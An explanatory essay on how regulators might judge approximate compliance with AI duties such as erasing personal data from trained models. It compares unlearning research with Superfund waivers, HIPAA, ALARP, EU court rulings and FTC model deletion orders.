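# Approximate compliance with AI obligations: what regulators accept and what proof they can ask for

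## Why can some AI obligations be met only approximately?

Approximate compliance means addressing everything a legal duty covers but falling measurably short of fulfilling it completely. Developers of artificial intelligence face this problem because several of their legal duties apply to what a trained model contains, or to everything it might ever produce. The best-known example is the right to erasure in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since 2018 has let people demand, with exceptions, that a company delete their personal data. Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Deletion You Can Check* that Article 17 does not define how to test a trained model for what remains of the data.

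*AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, describes ongoing work by a doctoral student, Yael Eiger, and two collaborators on how people can use chatbots to find personal information about individuals. Suppose a chatbot that answers without searching the web gives strangers a woman's private mobile number, and she asks the developer to erase it. The developer finds the web page containing the number in its training data, deletes the page and tells her so, but the next day the chatbot still gives the number to anyone who asks.

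Deleting a page's row from the training data keeps the page out of the next model the developer trains, but it doesn't change the current model, which has already been trained on it.

### From the database to the weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which together determine how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Training is the process that sets the weights. Software takes a small batch of texts, measures how badly the current weights predict them, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the average error, or loss, on that batch. Then it takes the next batch. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, write a single step roughly like this:

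w(next) = w − η · (1/b) · Σ ∂L(xᵢ)/∂w

The weights are w, the number of records in the batch is b, each record is xᵢ, the loss is L and the size of the nudge is η. The derivative measures how the loss on one record changes as the weights change. The woman's web page is one of many records. Training averages its effect with those of the other records in the batch and uses the average to change the weights, which contain no record of who contributed what. Every later step starts from weights that her page has changed. A developer could log her page's contribution and subtract it, as one technique does, but the page's influence on the later steps would remain.

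LaLonde's *Explaining model disgorgement* compares removing training data from a trained model to getting the butter back out of a baked cake. The comparison works, except that a model memorises only some of its training data, while all of the butter is in the cake. Memorised data is stored in the weights so that someone can recover all or part of it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard test, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and checks whether it continues with the other 50 verbatim.

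Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran a similar test on personal data. They collected 483 e-mail addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from the Pile, a large public training collection, and prompted six Pythia models trained on it with up to 80 tokens of the text just before each item. The largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, compared with 2.7% for the smallest. E-mail addresses came out most often, at nearly 20% for the largest model. Phone numbers came out much less often, at about 6 out of 142, as calculated from the percentages.

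Such results may overstate memorisation. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested a different family of models in 32 languages and measured how much of each target already appeared in the prompt. For example, a prompt might contain the name from which an e-mail address was built, or a phone number one digit away from the target fax number. On a scale from 0 to 1, this overlap averaged 0.90 for the e-mail addresses the largest model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. When they kept only the prompts with little overlap, recovery fell to near zero in every language. Subramani and colleagues did not control for overlap, so their models may have guessed some of the e-mail addresses from the prompt.

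A model that correctly guesses a woman's number does her as much harm as one that has stored it, but the developer's remedy depends on which of these happened. Removing her page from the training data does little if the model can infer the number from the prompt.

If the weights do hold the number, the cleanest remedy is to retrain the model without her page. The page then has no influence on the new weights, and researchers use models retrained this way as the benchmark for methods that need less computation. Retraining is usually called the "gold standard", but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) put the term in quotation marks in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* because retraining guarantees nothing about outputs. A retrained model that has processed many other phone numbers could still generate hers. It could also infer sensitive information about her health by combining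 what it learned from data about similar people with a few facts in the prompt.

Retraining is also very expensive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs behind its released models, such as GPT-4.5. An older Epoch AI analysis found that the hardware and energy cost of a leading model's final run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. If that trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A developer could retrain once for a batch of requests, as Bogen and colleagues note, but each person would then have to wait for the next run.

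The cheaper option is output suppression, which uses filters or further training to stop a model from showing information it may still hold. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes such a procedure. The person sends links to the chats where their details appear, reasons for removal, and proof of identity. The company weighs the request against freedom of expression and the public interest, and may decline it. OpenAI gives "erasure" as one name for such a request, but it commits only to stopping the information "from appearing in ChatGPT responses".

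Suppression makes an output less likely but does not rule it out. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter blocking pictures of Spiderman must also contain enough information to recognise him. By the same reasoning, a filter that hides the woman's number keeps some form of it in the system.

### Impossible, too costly, or impossible to prove

A developer that tells the woman "we cannot erase your data" may mean any of three things, and a regulator should respond to each differently.

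An obligation may be possible to meet only approximately because no available method performs the required step. For example, nobody can find one person's page in the weights of a finished model and delete it, because the weights do not hold examples as separate entries. Open-ended targets are harder still. Bogen and colleagues observe that a developer can drop a particular paper on designing viruses from the training data, but cannot drop a general concept such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule, which a model may assemble from many different texts.

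People who call an obligation impossible to meet usually assume, however, that the developer will keep the model. Anyone who controls the weights can remove the woman's number from the model by deleting the weights. Bogen and colleagues think that requiring this at one person's request would probably be an extreme reading of Article 17, because the data of thousands of others went into the same model. They are probably right, but their argument is that deletion would be disproportionate, and a developer that claims only impossibility has not made that argument.

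A developer that says it can comply only approximately may mean that full compliance costs too much, as when it refuses to retrain a model. The cost of retraining depends partly on earlier design choices. LaLonde describes compartmentalisation, in which a developer trains smaller models on separate subsets of the data and combines them, so that a deletion request requires it to retrain only the small model that used the record. A developer cannot add this structure to a finished model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B, and Bogen and colleagues warn that it is very expensive at the scale of generative AI. Still, when a developer cites cost, a regulator has reason to ask what options the developer considered before training began.

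A developer may also do the required work and be unable to prove it. Thudi and colleagues showed that training with a record and training without it can lead to the same weights. Each training step uses only the average effect of a batch of records, so a dishonest developer can look for a batch without the record that has an almost identical average effect. It can then present a forged training log in which the record never appears, although it has not changed the model. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the weights alone whether a record was used in training, and has to examine the procedure. The 2021 experiments do not show whether forging a log is practical for today's largest models.

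Tests on a model's behaviour can also make a successful removal look like a failure. Membership inference estimates whether a given record was in the training data, and auditors often read a score near 0.5, which is no better than chance, as a sign that removal worked. Gulati and Wunder applied it to small models that they had fine-tuned (trained further on extra data) without the records in question. For one pairing of model and benchmark the score was 0.257, which an auditor would take for a failed deletion. Using better-matched comparison records moved it to 0.523. The models had under two billion weights and the experiment covered only fine-tuning, but a badly chosen comparison group could spoil an audit of a larger model just as easily.

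Someone who asks a provider to delete their data is worse placed than any auditor to check that it was done. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that the provider can compare the old model with the new one, while an outsider can only query the model in service. According to the paper, honouring a deletion request includes giving the user evidence that it worked.

### Approximate and partial compliance

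Suppose the developer does not retrain the model. It might instead adjust the weights so that, under a fixed set of prompts, the chance of the model producing her number falls from one in five to one in ten thousand. This is approximate compliance, and the remaining one-in-ten-thousand chance is the residual. Or the developer might delete the database row and filter the number out of responses, but leave the weights unchanged. This is partial compliance, because the developer has carried out only some parts of the duty. A regulator can judge approximate compliance by the size of the residual, but with partial compliance it has to ask how much the missing part matters. Developers therefore have an interest in passing off a missing part as a small residual.

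Whether a filter complies approximately or only partially depends on what the duty covers. If the duty covers only what the public can see, a filter that works 99.9% of the time complies approximately. If it also covers the model's weights, the filter leaves that part undone however well it works. Reported totals can hide this difference. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024 and counts 739,248 of them, or 98%, as completed "in whole or in part", which combines people who got everything they asked for with people who got only some of it.

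Obligations also differ in what they require of the developer. Under an obligation of result, it must bring about an outcome, and it is in breach if it fails, however hard it tried. Under an obligation of means, it must take suitable steps towards the outcome, and a regulator examines those steps. Lawyers in the French tradition make this distinction in ordinary contracts, where a carrier must deliver the parcel but a doctor need only treat the patient with proper care. If erasure is an obligation of result, the developer in the woman's case is in breach for as long as anyone can recover the number from the model. If it is an obligation of means, the adjusted weights and the filter might fully satisfy it.

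### Four duties

The distinctions sort four common AI duties as follows.

| Duty | Main obstacle | Usual shortfall | Result or means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing a person's data from a trained model | Cost of retraining; no method for deleting the data directly from the weights | Approximate if the developer alters the weights, partial if it only filters | Sounds like a result; developers tend to offer means |
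| Deleting a whole model | Proof | Partial: a copy or a derived model survives | Result |
| Marking AI-generated content | No method makes a mark permanent | Approximate: some marks disappear | Result for attaching the mark, means for its survival |
| Preventing dangerous outputs | No method covers every prompt and use | Approximate: some outputs get through | Means, in practice |

Deleting a model is the exception, because the developer can do it completely. LaLonde lists five cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, ordered a company to delete a model, including those against Everalbum and Ring. But it is hard to show that no backup survives and that the company has kept no newer model built from the old one.

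A developer can mark AI-generated content when it is produced but has little control over what happens to it afterwards. It can attach a signed label to every image file or embed a hidden statistical pattern in every text, but a screenshot drops the label and a thorough rewrite removes the pattern.

Of all these obligations, preventing dangerous outputs is the least suited to an obligation of result. Testers rely on proxies such as WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber risks, and compare a model's answers before and after suppression. A drop in accuracy on these questions does not show that no prompt will draw out the information. Bogen and colleagues add that innocuous outputs can serve harmful ends, and changing the model does not control what people do with them. If a regulator took it literally, a rule that a model must never help anyone build a weapon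 would forbid the release of any capable general-purpose model. Leaking a phone number harms one person, but leaking a working recipe for a pathogen could harm very many, so a remaining failure rate that is tolerable for erasure may be far too high for dangerous outputs.

If a regulator never accepts less than complete compliance, deletion requests become orders to destroy models, or the rule goes unenforced. But accepting every claim that deletion is too difficult would reward developers that train first and think about deletion afterwards. Bogen and colleagues want judges and policymakers to set reasonable expectations for imperfect, best-effort measures. That seems right, but it leaves open who decides what counts as best effort and what a developer must hand over to show that it made that effort.

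## How does the law treat duties that cannot be fully performed?

Judges and legislators have long had to decide how much incomplete performance to excuse. Their oldest answer is a Roman maxim, *impossibilium nulla obligatio est*, meaning that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. The jurist Celsus wrote it in the early second century, and it survives in the Digest, the collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian published in 533. Courts still follow the idea, mostly in contract cases, but they refuse to apply it in two situations that an AI developer may well be in.

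Impossibility generally does not excuse a party that caused it. In *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a company had hired a trawler that it could not lawfully use in Canada without a licence for its type of net. It applied for licences for the five trawlers it operated, received three, and gave them to other boats. It then argued that the hire contract had become impossible to perform. The Privy Council in London made it pay because the company itself had chosen not to license the hired trawler. A developer that pooled everyone's data in one model, when it could have trained smaller models on separate subsets, is in a similar position because it chose the design. The case against it is weaker, though, because it may not have foreseen the deletion requests.

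Courts also do not treat a duty as impossible just because it is expensive to perform. In *Davis Contractors v Fareham Urban District Council* (1956), builders had agreed to build 78 houses in eight months. They took 22 months, mainly because they could not find enough workers, and asked for more than the agreed price. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held them to the contract.

When a plea of impossibility does succeed, the duty usually ends and nothing replaces it. A regulator would rather have 90% of a clean-up than none, so legislators who expect incomplete performance tend to write a narrower excuse into the law in advance and attach conditions to it.

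### Groundwater that engineers cannot restore

The most developed excuse of this kind is in Superfund, the 1980 US law under which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cleans up polluted sites or makes the polluters do so. A clean-up must normally bring groundwater up to the standards in other environmental laws, such as drinking water limits. According to the National Academies' *Policy Implications of a Technical Problem*, the technical limits of groundwater clean-up were poorly understood when Congress passed the law and expanded it in 1986. Some industrial liquids are heavier than water and sink and lodge in cracks in the rock, where they keep dissolving for a very long time.

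The statute, *Cleanup standards* in the U.S. Code, lists six grounds on which EPA may choose a remedy that does not meet a standard. One is that compliance is "technically impracticable from an engineering perspective". Another covers a remedy that reaches an equivalent result by a different method, and a third applies where full compliance would create more risk than the alternatives. Cost is a ground only when the public fund pays for the clean-up and spending on one site would leave too little for others, so a polluter cannot use it to save its own money.

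A waiver lifts the particular standard and leaves the rest of the duty in force. The remedy must still protect human health and the environment. Woolford and Cheatham (2011) tell their EPA colleagues in *Clarification of OSWER's 1995 Technical Impracticability Waiver Policy* that this is a separate and independent requirement. When the water cannot be restored, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Remedial investigation/feasibility study and selection of remedy*, EPA expects to stop the plume (the body of contaminated water) from spreading, keep people from being exposed to it, and evaluate further ways of reducing the risk.

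EPA must also publish its finding with an explanation and supporting documents. If contaminants remain at the site, EPA must review the remedy at least every five years and report the results to Congress. A state can challenge a waiver of one of its standards in federal court, and it wins if substantial evidence does not support the finding. If the state loses, it can still have its standard enforced by paying the extra cost.

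EPA's *Summary of Technical Impracticability Waivers at National Priorities List Sites* counts 91 waivers at 85 sites between 1988 and 2011, a small share of the well over a thousand sites that have been on the list. Nearly all the waivers rested on more than one reason, most often complex geology and liquids trapped underground. EPA had estimates of the clean-up time for 56 of the waivers, and more than 90% of those estimates were over a century.

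At Pinette's Salvage Yard in Maine, for example, about 1,000 gallons of fluid containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, spilled from old transformers. The state limit for PCBs in groundwater was 0.5 parts per billion, and EPA measured up to 23. Because PCBs cling to soil particles, EPA waived that limit in 1989, but it set numerical targets for five other chemicals in the same water and aimed to keep the PCBs on the site. The decision shows which standard EPA gave up, by how much the water missed it, and what EPA still meant to achieve.

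Waivers go out of date because they depend on what engineers can do at the time. In 1995 EPA headquarters expected its regional offices to use a waiver at every site with the heavy, sinking liquids. By 2011 contractors were treating such liquids underground with heat, chemical oxidation and bacteria, and Woolford and Cheatham told the regions to stop relying on the 1995 memorandum and not to treat the presence of these liquids as sufficient grounds for a waiver. But the new policy governs new decisions. For existing remedies, the five-year review checks whether they still protect people. The statute does not require EPA to reconsider whether full clean-up has become practicable, so a waiver can stay in place after it has.

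The alternative to a waiver is a softer standard, but that has a drawback too, because compliance can be hard to judge. The National Academies' *Remedial Objectives, Remedy Selection, and Site Closure* describes this problem for clean-ups that must remove contamination "to the maximum extent practicable". Regulators may face the same difficulty under the EU's AI Act, which ties some duties to what is technically feasible.

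### Remainders that the law tolerates from the start

A waiver presupposes that someone has tried, or at least studied, full compliance. Other laws allow for some remaining risk from the start. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital may share patient records more freely once it has removed what identifies the patients. Nobody can guarantee that every patient will stay unrecognisable, since a rare diagnosis and a home town may be enough to identify someone. One permitted way of de-identifying records therefore relies on an expert's judgement of the risk.

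Under HIPAA's expert determination rule, reproduced in the Network for Public Health Law's *HIPAA Expert Determination De-Identification Method* (2019), a person with knowledge of accepted statistical methods must determine that the risk is "very small" that an "anticipated recipient" could identify someone from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results that justify this conclusion. The rule gives no number for "very small". In a later guide, the Network for Public Health Law (2020) explains that there is no uniform standard, and that the expert decides what the term means for the data set and its surroundings. The rule has no time limit either, although some experts set one because the risk changes as other data becomes available.

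The regulator does not approve the release beforehand, but it can inspect the expert's written analysis if something goes wrong. The rule does not require the expert to be independent of the organisation releasing the data, so a hospital could in principle look for an expert who interprets "very small" generously. The written analysis is the main protection against this, because another statistician can read it and disagree.

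The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) itself sets the levels of natural defects at which it will treat a food as adulterated. Its *Food Defect Levels Handbook* lists these levels for insect fragments, mould, rodent hair and similar matter. For chocolate, the level is an average of 60 or more insect fragments per 100 grams across six samples. FDA says it sets these levels because it is economically impractical for farmers and manufacturers to produce food that is entirely free of harmless natural defects.

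FDA can act against poor manufacturing practice whatever the count, so a manufacturer with 50 fragments per 100 grams could still face enforcement. FDA also warns that the levels are not a target and that actual averages are much lower. The federal regulation, as published by FindLaw, requires manufacturers to reduce natural defects "to the lowest level currently feasible". It also forbids them to mix a lot that is over the limit with a cleaner one, even if the mixture would pass. FDA may lower the levels as technology improves.

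### As low as reasonably practicable

British law builds the tolerance into the duty itself. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and safety engineers express the same standard as reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal defined "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a rock fall in a coal mine. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner meets the duty only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

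This differs from an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance for inspectors at Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), starts from the presumption that the employer will adopt the measure, and the employer may have to pay for it even if it costs more than it is worth. The larger the risk, the further the cost may exceed the benefit. HSE gives two deliberately extreme examples. Spending £1 million to keep five workers from bruising their knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. HSE admits that it has no formula for cases in between.

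Inspectors usually compare the employer's measures with good practice, so they seldom have to do the weighing themselves. Good practice means standards that HSE has recognised after discussion with employers, unions and others. An employer who wants to do something different must show HSE that it works at least as well. A stricter standard that a few leading firms have adopted does not bind the rest until HSE has evaluated it. Where a technology is too new to have recognised practice, the employer follows whatever existing practice applies and then has to consider from first principles what more it could do.

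The duty never lapses, and employers get no temporary excuse from it. They should periodically look at new methods of control, though HSE accepts that bringing old plant up to modern standards may cost too much. HSE should press for stronger controls if evidence shows that a hazard is worse than people had thought, and can allow some relaxation if it is milder. HSE tells its inspectors that some people will still be hurt, because the only way to eliminate a risk is to stop the activity.

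The word "gross" may not be secure. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the 1974 Act, under which breaches are crimes. If a court ever dropped the word, employers could refuse any measure that cost more than it was worth. The European Commission, by contrast, argued that the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" was too weak to meet an EU directive on safety at work, but the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the case in 2007. An HSE notice about that dispute contrasts the British approach with that of countries that write the duty in absolute terms and leave judges to apply it flexibly.

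### Orders that judges soften

The Court of Justice of the European Union took that second approach in two judgments. The first, *UPC Telekabel Wien GmbH v Constantin Film Verleih GmbH* (2014), concerned kino.to, a website that offered films without the owners' permission. Two film companies asked an Austrian court to make the internet provider UPC Telekabel block the site. UPC objected that users could get around every available block and that some of the blocks were excessively expensive. On appeal, a Vienna court ordered UPC to keep its customers off the site but let it choose how. Dore (2015) calls this an "outcome obligation". Under Austrian law, however, UPC could avoid a fine by proving that it had taken all reasonable measures.

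The Austrian Supreme Court asked whether such an order was compatible with fundamental rights, and the Court of Justice held that it was. The provider could choose measures that suited its resources, and it would not have to make "unbearable sacrifices" because it could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable measures. The Court thought this limit justified in particular because the provider was "not the author of the infringement". It accepted that there might be no practicable way to stop the infringement completely, and noted that the right to intellectual property is not inviolable.

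They then required the measures to prevent access to the films or, at least, to make it difficult and have the effect of "seriously discouraging" the provider's customers from seeking it. A block that a determined user can get around may be enough if it makes access difficult for most people. The provider must also avoid cutting customers off unnecessarily from lawful material, and customers must be able to challenge the block in court. The provider must have a chance to defend its measures before a court fines it.

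The judges did not say how much discouragement is serious enough. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *UPC Telekabel Wien* (2014) included the criticism that the ruling's biggest deficiency was its lack of guidelines for judging the measures. The Austrian court had asked about measures that anyone could easily circumvent without technical knowledge. The Court of Justice found it unnecessary to answer that question because it had answered the more general one, which left national courts without guidance on the weakest blocks.

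In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the test to personal data. People in the EU can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name, a right now based on Article 17 of the GDPR. In 2015 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, told Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine worldwide. Google removed them only from its European versions, and later offered to block the results for users whose internet addresses appeared to be in the person's home country. The CNIL found this insufficient and fined Google €100,000.

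Worldwide removal was technically possible, and the judges agreed that it would fully meet the law's objective. But they held that EU law did not require it, since many countries do not recognise the right to have links removed and EU legislators had not weighed privacy against access to information outside the Union. Google had to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for all member states. Where necessary, it also had to take measures that prevented or at least seriously discouraged people searching from the EU from reaching the links through other versions. The judges cited *Telekabel* by analogy on this point and left the French court to decide whether Google's measures were good enough. A national authority may still order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved.

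### The devices compared

| Device | Who decides | What they must show | What replaces full performance | Does the excuse expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superfund waiver | EPA, usually a regional head; a state can go to court | Site evidence that engineers cannot practicably reach the standard | Containing the plume, preventing exposure, evaluating further risk reduction | No end date; EPA reviews the remedy at least every five years |
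| HIPAA expert determination | A qualified expert, whom the data holder may choose | A "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify someone | A written record of methods and results | Not under the rule; some experts set a date |
| Food defect levels | FDA, food by food | Defects below the published level | Good manufacturing practice, the lowest feasible level, no blending | FDA may change the level as technology improves |
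| Reasonably practicable | The employer first, then HSE or a court | Gross disproportion between the sacrifice and the risk | Every measure that is not grossly disproportionate | The duty continues; new methods or evidence reopen the question |
| *UPC Telekabel* | The provider chooses measures; a national court judges them | That it took all reasonable measures | Blocking that at least seriously discourages users and spares lawful content | The judgment sets no date |
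| *Google v CNIL* | The search engine chooses measures; a national authority or court judges them | That the measures prevent or seriously discourage access from the EU | Removal across the EU, with safeguards against workarounds | The judgment sets no date; an authority may order more |

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Superfund fits AI less well than it first appears to. EPA cannot make a plume disappear by ordering it, but a developer can always delete its model. The developer's argument against full compliance is therefore about cost and proportion, and Superfund gives private polluters no waiver on those grounds. Some users will also work hard to get past a model's filter, whereas nobody helps contaminated water reach a well. Superfund's five-year review interval suits rock and water but would be far too long for models that developers replace within months.

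The words "anticipated recipient" make HIPAA's standard hard to apply to AI models. A hospital that gives records to one university can name the recipient, consider what other data the university holds, and bind it by contract. But anyone can question a public chatbot or download a model with open weights. An expert would have to assess the risk posed by the most capable and persistent of these people, which makes it much harder to establish that the risk is "very small". European data protection authorities face a similar question when they decide whether a trained model is anonymous.

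FDA can tolerate insect fragments in food because they do no harm, and it can act against a product that harms consumers even if the product is within the defect level. A leaked phone number does harm someone. Sampling is also less reliable for models. Six samples of chocolate give a fair idea of the rest of the lot, but a model's failure rate depends on the prompts, and an attacker chooses the prompts that work. However, FDA's ban on diluting a defective lot by blending it with a clean one does carry over to models. Suppose a model gives out a woman's number in one of every five attempts to obtain it. If the developer tested those attempts together with a million unrelated questions, the reported leak rate would be almost zero, and a regulator should reject that figure.

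The British test looks the most adaptable, because it explicitly considers cost and puts the burden of proof on the party that creates the risk. But it requires an estimate of that risk. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for hazardous installations such as chemical plants, has inspectors compare the cost of a measure with the deaths and other losses it would avoid, relative to the baseline risk. Suppose a safeguard costs £100 million a year and would eliminate an AI model's contribution to the risk of a disaster that would kill a million people. If that contribution is a one-in-a-million chance each year, the safeguard saves one expected life a year, and the developer could argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate. If it is one in a thousand, the safeguard saves an expected thousand lives a year at £100,000 each, and the developer plainly has to pay. No accident record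 can show which probability is right. Because the developer bears the burden of proof, this uncertainty counts against it, but a regulator that relied on the burden of proof alone could justify almost any demand.

A developer would most like to cite *Telekabel*, but the judges were lenient there because UPC carried other people's traffic and had not put the films online. An AI developer, by contrast, selected the data, trained the model and sells access to it. *Google v CNIL* partly answers that objection, since the judges applied the "seriously discouraging" test to a company's own processing of personal data. But they applied it only to workarounds. Google had to remove the links from its results for every EU country, and the tolerance covered people in the EU who reached them through a foreign version. The duty also concerned only what a search for someone's name displays, so hiding the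 link fully performed it. If erasure from an AI model extends to the weights, a developer that only filters a number out of the answers is asking for tolerance on the main duty, which neither judgment allows.

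## What have FTC deletion orders required, and what proof has the agency accepted?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began ordering companies to destroy models in 2019. As written, its orders leave less room for approximate compliance than British safety law or the Court of Justice does. The company must delete every affected model by a fixed date and confirm in writing that it has done so.

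Deletion orders fill a gap in the FTC's powers. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company trained a model on photos it had promised not to use, an order to delete only the photos would let it keep the model.

Most of the orders are settlements. The company neither admits nor denies the allegations, but it accepts the order's terms, gives up its right to challenge them, and can face penalties if it later breaches them. The wording therefore shows what the agency could get a company to sign, and is weaker evidence of what a judge would order after a trial.

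### Which models the orders cover

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data through an app called GSRApp. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required the company to delete that data and everything it had derived from the data, even partly, and expressly counted algorithms and equations among the things to be deleted. The company had ten days from the order's effective date to delete the material and another 20 to confirm the deletion under oath. It also had to name everyone it had shared the data with.

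But Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018, so there was hardly a company left to carry out the order. According to the Benton Institute, it answered neither the complaint nor the request for a judgment against it. Aleksandr Kogan, who had developed the app, and Alexander Nix, the former chief executive, settled with the FTC in 2019. Both had to delete the data and any related work product.

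The FTC issued its first model deletion order against a company still in business to Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The agency's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* introduced the term "Affected Work Product", meaning any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from Ever's users. Later orders reused the term. The final order, of 7 May 2021, gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts, and 90 days to delete the models and any face embeddings (lists of numbers that describe a face) created without the person's agreement.

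The definition of affected work product has no minimum, so it covers a model trained on one Ever customer's face among ten million others as well as a model trained only on Ever customers' faces. It depends on how the company developed the model, so Everalbum could not have kept one by showing that it had memorised nobody's face, or by adjusting the weights until the users' influence was very small. Customers who consented could save their own face embeddings, but the duty to delete models covered data from all of Ever's users, including those who had consented. This duty is an obligation of result, and it leaves no room for approximate compliance. The settlement, with a small photo company, did not raise the question of whether such a rule is proportionate for a model trained on most of the public internet.

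In 2022 the FTC applied the same remedy to children's data. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, owned Kurbo, a weight-management app that collected health information from children as young as eight. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*, no earlier case under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) had ended in an order to delete models. The FTC announced that the court had approved the settlement on 3 March 2022. WW could keep a child's existing data if it later got a parent's consent, but it had to destroy the models within 90 days.

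Edmodo, an online classroom service, settled in May 2023 on slightly narrower terms. The Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023) limited affected work product to models that used children's data collected without a parent's consent or a school's authorisation. It also excluded the services Edmodo provided to foreign governments. Edmodo had 60 days to destroy the data and 90 days to destroy the models, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Education Technology Provider Edmodo*.

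That month the agency also settled with Amazon over Alexa, its voice assistant, after alleging that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings for years and undermined parents' deletion requests. The FTC's *Stipulated Order* defines "Data Product" very broadly, to include inferences, predictions and any service that the data improved, but the duties attached to the term appear to apply only to future conduct. Security Magazine reported that Amazon would have to delete inactive child accounts and certain recordings and location data, and could not use such data to train its algorithms. A ban on further training leaves existing models as they are, so Amazon could apparently go on using an old version of Alexa's speech recognition that had learned from a child's recordings.

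The three Democratic commissioners nevertheless used the Alexa case to warn the companies then racing to train large models. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), they said that "machine learning is no excuse" for breaking the law. They obtained a stronger remedy against Ring, another Amazon company, in a settlement announced the same day.

Two later cases extended the remedy to other kinds of business. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. The FTC complained mainly about the harm the system did to shoppers. A settlement announced in December 2023 required the company to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. Avast, which makes security software, had sold its users' browsing records through a subsidiary, Jumpshot. In 2024 it agreed to delete the records it had transferred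 to Jumpshot and any products or algorithms Jumpshot had derived from them.

### The infeasibility clause in the Ring order

The FTC alleged that staff and contractors at Ring, which makes doorbells and home security cameras, had reviewed customers' private videos, and that the company had used videos to develop algorithms without proper consent. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment*, filed in June 2023, gave Ring 30 days to delete the recordings that staff or contractors had reviewed and annotated before March 2018. Ring had 90 days to delete face embeddings from the same period, as well as affected work product.

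The order makes an exception only for the models, which Ring must delete "unless such deletion is technically infeasible". If Ring relies on the exception, its chief executive must send the FTC a written statement within the same 90 days, sworn under penalty of perjury. The statement must identify each model that Ring is keeping, certify that deleting it is technically infeasible and give "a reasonable explanation". The chief executive must base the statement on personal knowledge or on experts whom it is reasonable to rely on.

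The Ring order does not define "technically infeasible", and the phrase is puzzling when applied to a whole model, because anyone who controls a model's files can delete them. The exception makes more sense for a model running on cameras in customers' homes, some of them offline, or for one built too deeply into another product to remove. Even then, the obstacle may be cost. Under Superfund, polluters cannot cite their own costs to show that a clean-up is technically impracticable. The Ring order has no such rule, so a company could be tempted to call a removal infeasible when it is only expensive.

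Ring's exception also lacks the published regulatory decision and regular reviews that come with a Superfund waiver. Ring makes the initial judgement itself, and its chief executive doesn't have to estimate how much the videos still influence the retained model, restrict the model's use or reconsider the decision when better methods appear. The FTC had previously given Everalbum a temporary exception. The company could keep material that a law or pending lawsuit required it to preserve, but it had to name the legal duty and confirm deletion under oath within 30 days of that duty ending.

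The FTC could still challenge a chief executive who certified infeasibility without good grounds, because the exception applies only if deletion really is infeasible. The agency could start from the name of the model and the explanation. It would have much less information if a company simply missed the deadline or quietly kept a model.

The order also requires Ring to consider only models "identified or reasonably identifiable" by Ring as products of the annotated videos, whereas Everalbum's order covered every model developed from its users' data, whether or not the company knew about it. Suppose Ring's contractors drew boxes around visitors in customers' videos in 2017, and engineers used the boxes to train a program that detects people. In 2020, they used that program to label the training data for its replacement. The replacement would derive partly from the customers' videos, but Ring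 might discover this only if somebody had recorded where the labels came from.

The limit makes sense because a company cannot delete a model it has no way of recognising. But the limit also rewards poor records, since a company that documents what each model was derived from will find more models to delete than one that documents nothing. The FTC's main protection is the word "reasonably", which lets the agency argue that a competent company would have recognised the model.

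The order is stricter about who must certify keeping a model than about who must confirm deleting one. Only the chief executive can certify that deletion is infeasible, but the ordinary confirmation of deletion comes from "Defendant", with no officer named. That confirmation must cover all the affected work product under the deletion clause, and the order does not explain how to word it if Ring has kept something under the exception.

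Both statements go to the FTC, and the deletion clause does not require anyone to publish them. A Ring customer cannot tell from the order alone whether the company deleted every affected model or certified that it could not.

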